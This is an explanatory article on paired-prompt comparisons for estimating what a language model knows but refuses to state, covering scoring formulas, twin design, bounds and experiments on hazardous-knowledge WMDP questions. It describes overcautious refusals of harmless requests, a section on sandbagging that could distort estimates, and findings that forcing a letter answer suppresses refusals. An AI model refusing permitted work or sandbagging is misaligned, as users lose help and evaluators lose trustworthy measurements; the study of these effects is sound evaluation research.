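# Paired prompts as a test of what a language model knows but refuses to say

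## Why a refusal leaves a model's knowledge unmeasured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a vast amount of writing, and many of the facts in that writing end up in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To measure this knowledge, testers ask the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This can underestimate the model's knowledge when it declines to answer, because most tests score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, even if the model knows the right one.

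Paired-prompt comparisons are an attempt to estimate how much a model knows but refuses to say, using the results on many pairs of prompts. For each pair, the tester takes a question the model may refuse (the original prompt) and writes a second one meant to need the same knowledge but draw fewer refusals (the twin prompt). For example, an overcautious model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen process on a Linux computer, because of the verb, but readily name the Linux command that ends a frozen process, even though both prompts need the same fact.

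### What it means for a model to know a fact

People usually say that a model knows a fact if it can state the fact, or use it to work something out, without looking it up. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,000 short questions, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The models have no search engine or other tool, so a right answer has to come from their parameters.

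That is a working definition, and people disagree about how well it captures knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) points out that a model can complete one sentence about a fact correctly and then fail on a paraphrase. It also asks whether a model really knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that Messi lives in Miami.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a measure of knowledge that does not depend on any single reply. For each question, such as where the Empire State Building is, they list plausible right and wrong answers ("NYC" and "New York City" both count as right) and pair every right answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge of that question is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, or from a small classifier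 that reads the model's internal computations. On about 1,700 questions and three open models, measured knowledge was higher with the classifier than with any output-based score, by a relative 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

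That result did not involve refusals. Even when a model answers freely, what it says can differ from what it knows. A refusal is another way the two can differ, and it leaves the tester with no answer to grade.

### Where refusals come from

A safety refusal is one given because the request looks harmful or forbidden. The Linux question is harmless, but the model has learned to avoid helping with killing and does the same when the question is about software.

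A model gives an uncertainty refusal when it is unsure of the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. In the sample non-answer, the model replies that it is not certain of the value without checking a reliable table.

Other refusals come from a separate filter, usually a classifier, that some companies run in addition to the model. The filter can stop an exchange before the model has written anything or partway through its reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use its Claude models, lists a request that the model write out its internal reasoning as one trigger. So a programmer who asks the model to give the date of a battle in a form with a field labelled "reasoning" may get a refusal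 because of that field, not because of the question about the battle.

The source of a refusal affects what it shows about the model's knowledge. A refusal due to uncertainty is some evidence that the model lacks the answer, though a model that refuses too readily may withhold answers it would have got right. A safety refusal is much weaker evidence either way. If a filter blocks the request before it reaches the model, the refusal provides no evidence about the model's knowledge.

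An outside tester often cannot tell whether a model refused because it lacks the knowledge or because it is withholding it, and the wording of the refusal rarely helps. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something invented or unanswerable, and another makes nearly the same request about a real and sensitive target. One template asks how to find somebody's phone number. The model should decline both prompts, for different reasons, and the replies look much alike. The researchers also examined the internal activity of three small open models and retrained versions of them. Both kinds of refusal shifted that activity in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement, where 1 means identical), and the differences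 showed up mainly in later layers. Someone with access to a model's internals might be able to use those differences to sort refusals, but testers of commercial models seldom have that access.

Filters make refusals harder to interpret. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a block by one of Anthropic's filters is distinct from a refusal by the model, but the programmer receives the same code, "refusal", for both. When another field names the filter's category, the programmer can tell that a filter was responsible. But that field can also be empty, and Anthropic describes the empty value as normal and permanent.

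Sometimes a weaker model answers in place of the one under test, so there is no visible refusal to classify. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard of this kind for people using the model to build their own AI. After critics objected, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguard visible.

Grading then blurs the difference between refusing and not knowing. The marking instructions in *Cortex* (2026), which follow a common three-way scheme, label "I don't know", an outright refusal and a vague reply all as "not attempted". That label is also hard to apply. Haas and colleagues had an automatic grader mark the same replies ten times and examined those with the least consistent marks. One question asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The model replied that the show never gives an exact number,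 and the grader counted this as an attempt in some runs but not in others.

### Three scores, and the guess inside each

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and refuses 20.

Raw accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, here 60%. Answered-only accuracy is the share of answered questions that it got right, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. Hidden accuracy is the share of refused questions that it would have answered correctly had it tried, which can't be calculated from the counts above.

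Write $C$ for correct answers, $W$ for wrong ones, $R$ for refusals and $h$ for hidden accuracy. Had the model answered everything, its score would have been

$$\frac{C + hR}{C + W + R}$$

which in the example is 60% if $h$ is 0 and 80% if $h$ is 1. The true figure could lie anywhere between. Anyone who takes one of the usual scores as a measure of what the model knows has, in effect, picked a value for $h$ without measuring it:

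| Score | Value of $h$ built into it | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 0 | 60% |
| c@1 | the raw accuracy, 60% | 72% |
| Answered-only accuracy | the answered-only accuracy, 75% | 75% |

The middle row is an older compromise that gives each unanswered question credit equal to the fraction of all test questions answered correctly. *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) recommends it for legal questions, where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

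Raw accuracy can be a reasonable measure. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal as wrong so that no model can improve its score by skipping hard items, which is fair for an exam. The refusals it describes also came mostly when the testers had removed the picture that a question depended on, so treating the answers as unknown to the model was probably close to correct. That assumption is less safe for the "hallucination rate" that Jackson and colleagues report. They calculate it as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get fully right, and explain it as how often the model answers wrongly when it does not know. This counts every skipped question as one the model did not know. But they had told the models to answer only when confident, and a cautious model might well have got some of the skipped questions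 right.

Answered-only accuracy can mislead because the refused questions may differ from the rest. The 75% figure is too high if the model refuses the harder questions, and may be too low if a filter blocks easy textbook questions because of their subject.

How a benchmark counts refusals can decide which of two models looks more knowledgeable. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of general knowledge, concludes that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B have equally broad knowledge because each gave a reply that matched the reference description for 38.8% of questions. But Llama gave false replies to 30.0% of questions and Gemma to 58.7%, so Llama declined about 31% and Gemma under 3%. Of the questions each model answered, Llama got 56% right and Gemma 40%. The two models have equally broad knowledge only if Llama would have failed almost all the questions it declined, and nobody tested whether it would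 have.

Refusals can also open a wide gap between a model's raw score and its score on the questions it answers, even on a single test. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) measured a raw score of 79.7% on one medical exam and 96.6% on the questions the model answered. They could not determine from outside what had caused the refusals.

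### Who needs to know hidden accuracy

Evaluators of dangerous knowledge probably have the most at stake. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 3,668 questions in its published version. The questions cover material close to the most dangerous information without including it. Researchers use them to gauge a model's risk and to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge.

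Li and colleagues argue that a low score means a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A high score does not prove danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the chemistry questions in November 2026, repeats the caution about high scores. But a low score can be misleading if testers count refusals as errors, because a model with a lot of hazardous knowledge can then score low by declining to answer. Li and colleagues note that attackers can get past a model's training to refuse, so an evaluator who wants to know what the model could reveal if its refusals fail needs to measure the knowledge it withholds.

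The standard way of scoring WMDP partly avoids the problem of refusals. The tester records which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, rather than what it would write, so the model cannot refuse. This requires access to the probabilities, which commercial services do not always give. Li and colleagues also considered this scoring insufficient for their own unlearned models. Because such a model might still hold the knowledge but refuse to answer, they also trained classifiers on its internal activity to look for traces of that knowledge.

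How much this matters depends on how often a model refuses. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) recorded refusals from only one of the models it tested, gpt-oss-120b, on 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry ones. However the refused questions were scored, the chemistry score would change by at most 1.7 points, well within its margin of error of 4.3. Guessing matters too, because a model that picks blindly among four options gets a quarter of the questions right on average, so a hidden accuracy of 25% on WMDP would not be a sign of hidden knowledge.

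Developers can also use the number to look for needless refusals. Bricken and colleagues, for example, describe Fable 5's filters as deliberately conservative and say that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. A developer can count how often a filter blocks harmless requests, as Anthropic does, but that count doesn't show what users lost. Hidden accuracy on the blocked questions indicates roughly how many of those refusals withheld a correct answer and how many spared the user a wrong one. The same applies when models refuse because they are uncertain. GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*, which criticises them for declining too much. Whether they did depends on how many of those questions they would have got right.

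Researchers who compare models run into this problem when one model refuses much more than the others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters blocked, the score was 93.18%, which ranked second. When refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows, because the lower one treats every blocked question as unknown and the higher one adds 37.6 points from Opus 4.8's correct answers.

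*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates how much knowledge models hold by asking them 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. It treats the estimates for heavily safety-tuned models as lower bounds, because refusals can hide tens of percentage points. Lower bounds that may be that far off are not much use for ranking models.

Hidden accuracy concerns answers that the model never gave, so testers can't count it directly and have to infer it from something the model did do. Paired prompts supply answers to twin questions, which testers can collect without special access. Testers also need some assumptions about how the twins relate to the originals before they can treat a good answer to one as evidence that the model knew the other. For the Linux question the inference is easy to accept, since both prompts call for one command and nothing more. It is harder to accept when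 the refused question asks for the usual dose of a medicine and its twin asks how the medicine works, because a model could easily know one and not the other.

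## How a paired-prompt comparison is built and computed

A paired-prompt comparison starts with questions that have known answers. The tester writes a paired prompt for each question, gives both to the same model several times, and labels every reply correct, wrong or refused. They use the originals the model answered to calculate how often a correct reply to the paired prompt goes with a correct reply to the original. The tester then applies that rate to the originals the model refused, for which the replies to the paired prompts are the only evidence.

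The same arithmetic applies outside language models. Survey researchers have the same problem when some respondents skip the question about income, and they deal with it in much the same way, by using something they know about every respondent to estimate the missing incomes.

### Choosing the questions

The set needs both questions that the model answers and questions that it refuses, preferably on the same subjects. Without the answered questions, researchers cannot calibrate the test to tell how strongly a correct answer to a question's twin indicates that the model knows the answer to the original question.

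How often a model refuses also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's question. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), Pan, Xu and colleagues made the same models refuse more or less often by changing only this prompt. The tester therefore has to use the same system prompt for all the originals.

Each question should have one short answer that a grader can check, and the answer key has to be right. Li audited the harder questions in the test of obscure facts described earlier and found that some had no single answer. "In what year was Putnam founded?" could refer to a town in Connecticut or to a county. Other questions had a wrong answer in the key, often because the public database behind them was out of date. Only about a quarter of the company headquarters that Li checked were still correct. A wrong key is especially harmful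 in a paired comparison, because a model that knows the fact loses the mark on the original and probably on the twin as well, so the model appears not to know it. After Li corrected the faulty answers, those questions all moved from the hardest of seven difficulty tiers to the third hardest, because the models had been answering them correctly.

Li also dropped questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as date arithmetic, because a correct answer would not show that the model had stored a fact.

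### Four kinds of twin

One way to write a twin is to change the answer format. In Li's test, a small Llama model was asked who first produced liquid helium and replied that it did not know. A twin could offer four names (James Dewar, William Ramsay, Lord Rayleigh and Heike Kamerlingh Onnes, who produced it in 1908) and ask for a letter. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, removing the options from WMDP's multiple-choice questions to make them open. They had to reword 13% to 43% of the questions, depending on the subject, because "Which of the following" makes no sense without a list. A format twin keeps the subject and nearly all the wording of the original. Its weakness is that recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and some blind guesses will be right.

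Another way to build a pair is to keep the fact and change the framing, as in the two Linux questions. A reasonable test of such a pair is whether a person who could answer one version could always answer the other. Even small changes of wording can fail this test. When Li added a country or a date to ambiguous questions in the hardest tier, without revealing the answer, about 30% of them became two tiers easier.

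The tester can also keep the question unchanged and add an instruction to answer it. In Li's test, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name the compiler of the *Hyakunin Isshu*, a classical anthology of Japanese poems, because it was not certain. The twin would be the same question plus a request for a best answer even if the model is unsure. Pan and colleagues used twins like this to compute their Refusal Index, a measure of how closely a model's refusals track its errors. They gave each model a set of questions, then repeated the ones it refused under a system prompt that required an answer to every question. Because the question stays the same, both prompts clearly need the same fact. But the method works best for refusals caused by uncertainty. A model that declined because a request looked harmful may well decline again, and the added instruction has no effect on a separate filter that blocks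 the subject.

The last kind of twin is a neighbouring question of equal difficulty, which is useful when the model won't answer any version of the original. Suppose a model refuses to say what year the Battle of Hastings was fought because the question is about violence. The tester could instead ask when the Camp David Accords were signed, a question in the same difficulty tier of Li's test. Li assigned the tiers by giving every question to six reference models of increasing strength and noting the weakest one that answered correctly, so two questions in the same tier are about equally hard for models in general.

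A neighbour is a much weaker twin than the others. Knowing that the accords date from 1978 does not help anyone with 1066, so a correct answer to a neighbour is hardly any evidence about the particular question the model refused. Neighbours are useful only for averages over many questions. Choosing them by eye is also risky, because two questions about the same thing can differ a lot in difficulty. Li found that, for things with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding year 47% of the time. For obscure things, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of pages mention a famous bridge by name but few mention when it opened. Difficulty also depends on the subject. Models' accuracy on founding years was 20 percentage points higher than prominence would suggest for academic journals, and 31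 points lower for towns.

### Why another model's answer is not a twin

Another approach, which may seem simpler, is to ask a different model that refuses less. This assumes that if an older Claude model answers a question that a newer one refuses, the newer one knows the answer too.

Li compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 72.6% on the test, with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 51.1%. In one of the harder tiers, the older model refused 15% of the questions and the newer one refused 85%. Li thinks refusals account for most of the gap if the newer model knows at least as much as the older one, but adds that the older model's answers only make this plausible. Newer models do not always know more. GPT-4o-mini scored 55.4% on the same test, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 62.2%, and Li could not tell whether the drop came from a loss of knowledge or a difference in the models'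 size.

A twin avoids this problem because the answer comes from the model under test. Li had this kind of evidence for the question about the Japanese anthology. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly named Fujiwara no Teika when it ran with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it replies. The answer was therefore in that model's parameters, regardless of what its predecessors could answer.

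### Running the prompts and labelling the replies

Twins should follow the same rules whether or not the model refuses the original, and ideally the person writing them does not know which originals it refuses. Otherwise the writer will tend to add more context and soften the wording more in twins of refused originals, which may make those twins easier than the ones used for calibration.

Each prompt goes into a new conversation, so that the reply to one cannot influence the reply to the other. All other settings stay the same. Extended thinking, for instance, raised Claude Opus 4.1's score on Li's test by 14.6 points and lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 11.0, which Li attributes largely to extra refusals. If a tester ran the originals without thinking and the twins with it, any difference between the replies could come from the setting, the twin or both.

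Repeated runs are necessary because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a question on one attempt and answer it on the next. Epifantsev and colleagues asked one model each open question ten times and another model eight times. For the first model, they sorted the questions into those it never refused, those it refused one to five times and those it refused more than five times. Li asked each question once with randomness set to zero, but notes that many commercial services do not guarantee identical replies even then.

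Repeated runs can also show whether the model knows the answer to a question it usually refuses. If it refuses a question in seven runs and answers it in three, those three answers are direct evidence of what it knows, and better evidence than its answers to any twin. They are still imperfect, because the model may be more likely to answer on the runs where it happens to hit on the right fact. For the final count, the tester can give each question its most frequent label or count it fractionally, so that this one counts as 0.7 of a refusal. Either rule is fine if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

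Epifantsev and colleagues labelled a reply a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I can't". This takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses refusals that change the subject, and it can mislabel a correct answer that names the Rolling Stones song "(I Can't Get No) Satisfaction". Li used a second language model as the grader and estimated from a manual check that it mislabelled 0.1% to 0.2% of replies. That is probably accurate enough for short factual answers, though vague replies remain hard for any grader.

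### The bounds that need no assumptions

Before using the twins at all, the tester can state the range that follows from letting hidden accuracy be anything from 0 to 1. If $a$ is raw accuracy and $r$ the share of questions the model refused, then

$$a \;\le\; \text{true accuracy} \;\le\; a + r$$

The economist Charles Manski worked out bounds of this kind for data with some missing outcomes in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). The bounds hold whatever the reason for the refusals, and only more answers or added assumptions can narrow them.

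If a model refuses 400 of 1,000 test questions and answers 420 of the other 600 correctly, its raw accuracy is 42%. Counting every refused question as correct gives an upper bound of 82%. Answered-only accuracy is 70%. The range from 42% to 82% is too wide for most purposes, but it is worth reporting because it shows how much any narrower figure depends on assumptions.

### Estimating hidden accuracy from the twins

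Suppose the tester now runs a twin for each of the 1,000 questions, and the model answers all of them.

| | Twin right | Twin wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Original wrong | 80 | 100 | 180 |
| Original refused | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The top two rows are for calibration. On questions where the model answered both prompts, it got the original right in 400 of the 480 cases where it got the twin right, or 83.3%. This percentage is the transfer rate. When the model got the twin wrong, it still got the original right in 20 of 120 cases, or 16.7%.

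The refused originals form the third row. The model got the twin right for 300 of them and wrong for 100. If the two rates from the answered questions also hold here, then about 83.3% of the 300 and 16.7% of the 100 are questions the model would have got right had it tried. In general,

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hidden accuracy} ={}& P(\text{twin right} \mid \text{refused}) \times P(\text{original right} \mid \text{twin right, answered}) \\
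&+ P(\text{twin wrong} \mid \text{refused}) \times P(\text{original right} \mid \text{twin wrong, answered})
\end{aligned}
$$

With the numbers from the table,

$$0.75 \times 0.833 + 0.25 \times 0.167 = 0.667$$

Hidden accuracy is 66.7%, or about 267 of the 400 refused questions. Adding these to the 420 questions the model answered correctly gives 687 out of 1,000, a total accuracy of 68.7%.

Epidemiologists call this method standardisation, and Miguel Hernán and James Robins explain it in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2020). To compare deaths in a town with a younger population and one with an older population, a researcher can calculate the death rate at each age in the first town and apply those rates to the ages of the people in the second. In a paired-prompt comparison, the twin's result takes the place of age. The tester uses the answered questions to calculate how often the model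 gets the original right for each twin result, then applies those rates to the mix of twin results among the refused questions.

Without the twins, the obvious guess for hidden accuracy would have been the answered-only accuracy of 70%. The estimate is 3.3 points lower because the model got 80% of the twins right where it had answered the original and 75% where it had refused. If the two percentages had been equal, the estimate would have been exactly 70%.

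The twins can move the estimate further when the gap between the two calibration rates, here 83.3% and 16.7%, is wider. If the model were equally likely to get the original right whether it got the twin right or wrong, the twins would carry no information and the formula would always return answered-only accuracy. Neighbouring questions have almost no gap. A good twin has a wide one, so testers should publish both rates.

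Skipping the calibration means assuming the two rates are 100% and 0%. Pan and colleagues do this when they combine their two passes into one error rate, using the first-pass answer where there is one and the second-pass answer where the model had refused. This is a natural choice for their kind of twin, which is the same question with an instruction to answer. With the numbers in the table, it would put hidden accuracy at 75% and total accuracy at 72%. But they repeated only the questions the model had refused, so they could not see whether the instruction also changed its answers to the others. Repeating all the questions would show this.

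The model will usually refuse some twins too. Suppose it refused 40 of the 100 twins listed as wrong in the third row. Ideally, the tester would treat "twin refused" as a third result with its own calibration rate, but that requires questions where the model answered the original and refused the twin, and there may be very few. A safe alternative is to calculate bounds. Of the other 360 refused originals, those with right twins contribute 250 expected correct answers and those with wrong twins contribute 10. The 40 originals whose twins were refused contribute between 0 and 40. Hidden accuracy is then between 65% and 75%, and total accuracy is between 68% and 72%.

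### If the transfer rate is lower for refused questions

The calculation borrows the transfer rate from questions the model answered. Nobody can observe the rate for the refused ones, so the tester should try other values and report how the result changes:

| Transfer rate on refused questions | Hidden accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 79.2% | 73.7% |
| 83.3% (as measured) | 66.7% | 68.7% |
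| 60% | 49.2% | 61.7% |
| 0% | 4.2% | 43.7% |

If the true rate is 60%, hidden accuracy falls from 66.7% to 49.2%, meaning the model would know about half of what it refuses to say instead of two-thirds. Total accuracy falls less, from 68.7% to 61.7%, because the refused questions are only 40% of the test. The estimate of hidden accuracy, which is usually the one people want, is therefore less stable than the estimate of total accuracy.

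The table varies only one of the two rates. The other rate, for originals whose twin was answered incorrectly, matters less in this example because it applies to only 100 of the 400 refused questions.

### Correcting for guesses

Lucky guesses inflate multiple-choice scores, but the tester can allow for them. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks blindly on the rest. Its score $s$ on questions with $m$ options will be about

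$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

A score of 75% on four options therefore means that the model knows about 67% of the answers: it knows two-thirds and guesses a quarter of the remaining third correctly. (That this matches the 66.7% in the worked example is a coincidence.)

When to apply the correction depends on which prompt has the options. If the original prompts are multiple-choice, the estimate of hidden accuracy includes the lucky guesses the model would have made on them, so the correction comes at the end. In the worked example, it would reduce the estimate from a hidden accuracy of 66.7% to 55.6% known.

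If the originals are open questions and only the twins have options, lucky guesses on the twins can bias the result even after calibration. A lucky guess on the twin usually goes with a wrong answer to the original and so lowers the transfer rate, but this corrects for guessing only if luck accounts for the same share of correct twins among the answered and the refused questions. Suppose the model knows 80% of the facts in the questions it answers and 40% of those in the questions it refuses, and that it answers the open original correctly exactly when it knows the fact. It will get 85% of the twins right in the first group and 55% in the second, and lucky guesses will make up 6% and 27% of those correct answers. The transfer rate measured on the answered questions, 94%, is then too high for the refused ones, and the formula gives a hidden accuracy of 52% instead of 40%. Correcting the twin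 scores for guessing first gives the right figure.

The correction has its own weak point, which is the idea that a model guesses blindly. Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured certain answer letters and could sometimes answer from the options alone, without the question. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the standard formula will then credit it with knowledge it does not have. (Partial knowledge of that kind may still matter to someone assessing risk, but it is not the same as knowing the answer.)

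A model can also guess the answers to open questions. Many of Li's questions ask for a computer scientist's field of research, and a model with no information about the person can name a popular field and sometimes be right. Li therefore asks for a second detail, such as a paper, an institution or a co-author, which is much harder to guess. Asking for a second detail also works for open twins.

### The four assumptions

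The bounds hold without any assumptions about the model. The estimate depends on four.

The twin must require the same knowledge as the original. If the twins are all a little easier than the originals, calibration corrects for this, because more originals will be wrong when their twins are right and the transfer rate will fall. Calibration cannot correct for a mismatch that is worse for the refused questions than for the answered ones. Suppose a model taking a medieval history quiz answers the questions about cathedrals and refuses those about battles. If the cathedral twins require the same date as the originals, but the battle twins require only the century, the transfer rate from the cathedrals will be much too high for the battles.

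The twin must not give the answer away. For the question "In what year was Hunan Normal University founded?", a careless tester might write the twin "Which university in Hunan was founded in 1938?", which contains the answer. If all the twins leak like this, the model gets nearly all of them right and the estimate returns to answered-only accuracy, so the twins are useless but do little harm. Leaks do real damage when the tester skips calibration and takes the twins' score as hidden accuracy, or when only the twins of refused questions leak, perhaps because the tester rewrote those more heavily to avoid another refusal. The tester can check for leaks by giving the twins to a small model that is unlikely to know the facts. If it does well, the twins are probably leaking.

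The rates measured on answered questions must also hold for refused ones. In statistical terms, the missing answers must be "missing at random" among questions with the same twin result, meaning that whether the model refuses is unrelated to whether it would have been right. That is believable for a filter that reacts to a single word, but much less so for a model that refuses when unsure, because it is more likely to get those questions wrong. The twin result captures part of that difference but may not capture all of it. The table of transfer rates is meant to probe this assumption.

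The method also requires the model to try to answer correctly, because it takes a wrong answer to a twin as a sign that the model lacks the fact. If the model is sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, a wrong answer is no longer reliable evidence of that. Sandbagging only on the twins of refused questions would be enough to lower the estimate. In the worked example, if the model deliberately missed 100 of the 300 twins it got right in the third row, measured hidden accuracy would drop from 66.7% to 50%, and the counts would not reveal that the errors were deliberate.

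The data can only partly test these assumptions. A low transfer rate or a small gap between the two calibration rates is a warning sign that the twins are poor matches. But the counts include no correct or wrong answers to the refused originals, so they cannot show whether the transfer rate for those prompts is 83% or 60%.

### Reporting the sampling error

Even if all four assumptions hold, the estimate comes from a limited number of questions, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different figure. Three quantities in the formula carry this kind of error: the share of refused questions whose twin was right, and the two calibration rates. Call them $t$, $q_1$ and $q_0$, and let $n_r$, $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the numbers of questions behind them. The standard error of hidden accuracy is approximately

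$$\sqrt{(q_1-q_0)^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{n_r} + t^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{n_1} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{n_0}}$$

In the worked example, the three question counts are 400, 480 and 120, and the standard error is 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval for hidden accuracy extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 62.5% to 70.8%. The margin for total accuracy is about 3.4 points either way if the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a larger pool.

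Nearly half of the variance in hidden accuracy comes from the first term, which shrinks only as the number of refused questions grows. With 20 refused questions instead of 400, and everything else unchanged, the margin would be about 13 points. If a model rarely refuses, there are too few refused questions to estimate its hidden accuracy well, though its refusals also have little effect on its overall score.

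Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, because a model that knows a fact on one run will usually know it on the next. If the model gave the same reply every time, treating ten runs of 400 questions as 4,000 independent observations would make the interval about three times too narrow. The easiest remedy is a bootstrap. A computer draws 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and keeps each question together with its twin and all its runs. It recalculates hidden accuracy, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Questions about the same person or event should also be drawn as a group.

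The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for uncertainty about the transfer rate. A transfer rate of 60% gives an estimate of 49.2%, far below the interval's lower end of 62.5%, and collecting more questions would narrow the interval without closing that gap. A useful report therefore gives the full table of counts, the worst-case bounds, the estimate with its interval, and the estimate under at least one less favourable transfer rate. Readers who distrust the tester's transfer rate can use the counts to recalculate the estimate with their own.

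## The view that refusals mostly hide answers the model has

Nobody can measure the transfer rate for refused questions, so testers have to assume one based on why they think models refuse. Some researchers think refusals mostly hide answers the model has. A model learns its facts in the first and longest stage of training, when it learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers later teach it to refuse, in a much shorter stage that steers it away from certain subjects and phrasings but probably removes few facts. If so, whether a model refuses depends on how a request looks, and the model should know the answers to refused questions about as often as it knows the answers to the rest.

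The Linux question is the easiest case, because a model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen process clearly still has the answer. People who hold this view think most refusals also hide an answer the model has. They expect the model to answer once the request is reworded, even if the new wording supplies no facts.

### Asking for a letter instead of a sentence

Epifantsev and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the 3,668 WMDP questions in two forms. In the open form, which had no answer options, they counted refusals over ten runs for Llama and eight for Qwen. In the multiple-choice form, they told the model to give only a letter. They took the model's most probable token (a word or piece of a word) as its answer and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal.

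Llama refused in about 10% of its open replies and Qwen in just over 1%. In multiple choice, refusals almost disappeared, even on the questions that Llama had refused in more than half of its open attempts. Llama also picked the right letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it had never refused. The researchers found no statistically significant correlation between refusals in the open form and correct answers in multiple choice. In several subjects, accuracy was at least as high on the questions the model usually refused.

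Qwen refused too rarely for a firm comparison. Of 67 questions that it had refused at least once, it got 40 (60%) right in multiple choice, where blind guessing would get 25%.

Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that, in multiple-choice questions, the model "demonstrably retrieves and deploys" knowledge that it declines to state in the open form. They were mainly concerned with safety testing, where a multiple-choice score can be good evidence of what a model knows without indicating whether it would refuse a real request.

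If a model does equally well on the twins of refused and answered questions, its hidden accuracy would match its answered-only accuracy, as this view predicts. But Epifantsev and colleagues recorded only whether each open reply was a refusal, not whether it was right, so their data contain no answered-only accuracy and no transfer rate. Llama's hidden accuracy would be about 50% if it gets half of the open questions it answers right, but about 15% if it gets only 15% right. The lower figure is possible even if Llama does well on the twins, because picking a letter can be much easier than producing the answer. The experiment is decent evidence that Llama knows the answers to refused questions about as well as the answers to the others, but it doesn't show how many of either it could produce correctly.

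### What happens inside the model

Epifantsev and colleagues also investigated why the refusals disappear. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, and develops its prediction of the next token gradually across them. The researchers used the tuned lens, a method that trains a small translator for each layer to show what the model would predict from the processing done up to that point.

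In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumps between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looks the same whether or not the model refuses the open form. To track refusals, the researchers measured the probability of the word "I", which begins 99.5% of Llama's refusals ("I cannot...") and only 1.7% of its other replies. In the open form, this probability rises gradually from about layer 11, and rises higher on questions that Llama usually refuses. In multiple choice, it stays close to zero in every layer. The researchers suggest that the model settles on a letter quickly, which keeps the slower refusal from building up.

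They then measured how closely the model's internal activity matched a "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activity on prompts it refuses and on prompts it answers, calculated from a separate set of prompts. At layer 11 of Llama, the cosine similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 for open questions that the model usually refused. For the same questions in multiple choice, it was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. Plainly harmful prompts scored about 0.34, so even the open questions produced a fairly weak signal. Removing this direction from the model's activity in multiple choice hardly changed the probabilities of the answer letters. This is some of the best support for the view, because it suggests that Llama's refusals and its answers depend on partly separate processes.

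The last experiment tested cause and effect by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. The researchers switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters, using questions that Llama usually refused in the open form but got right in multiple choice. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off ten random heads in the same layers had little effect.

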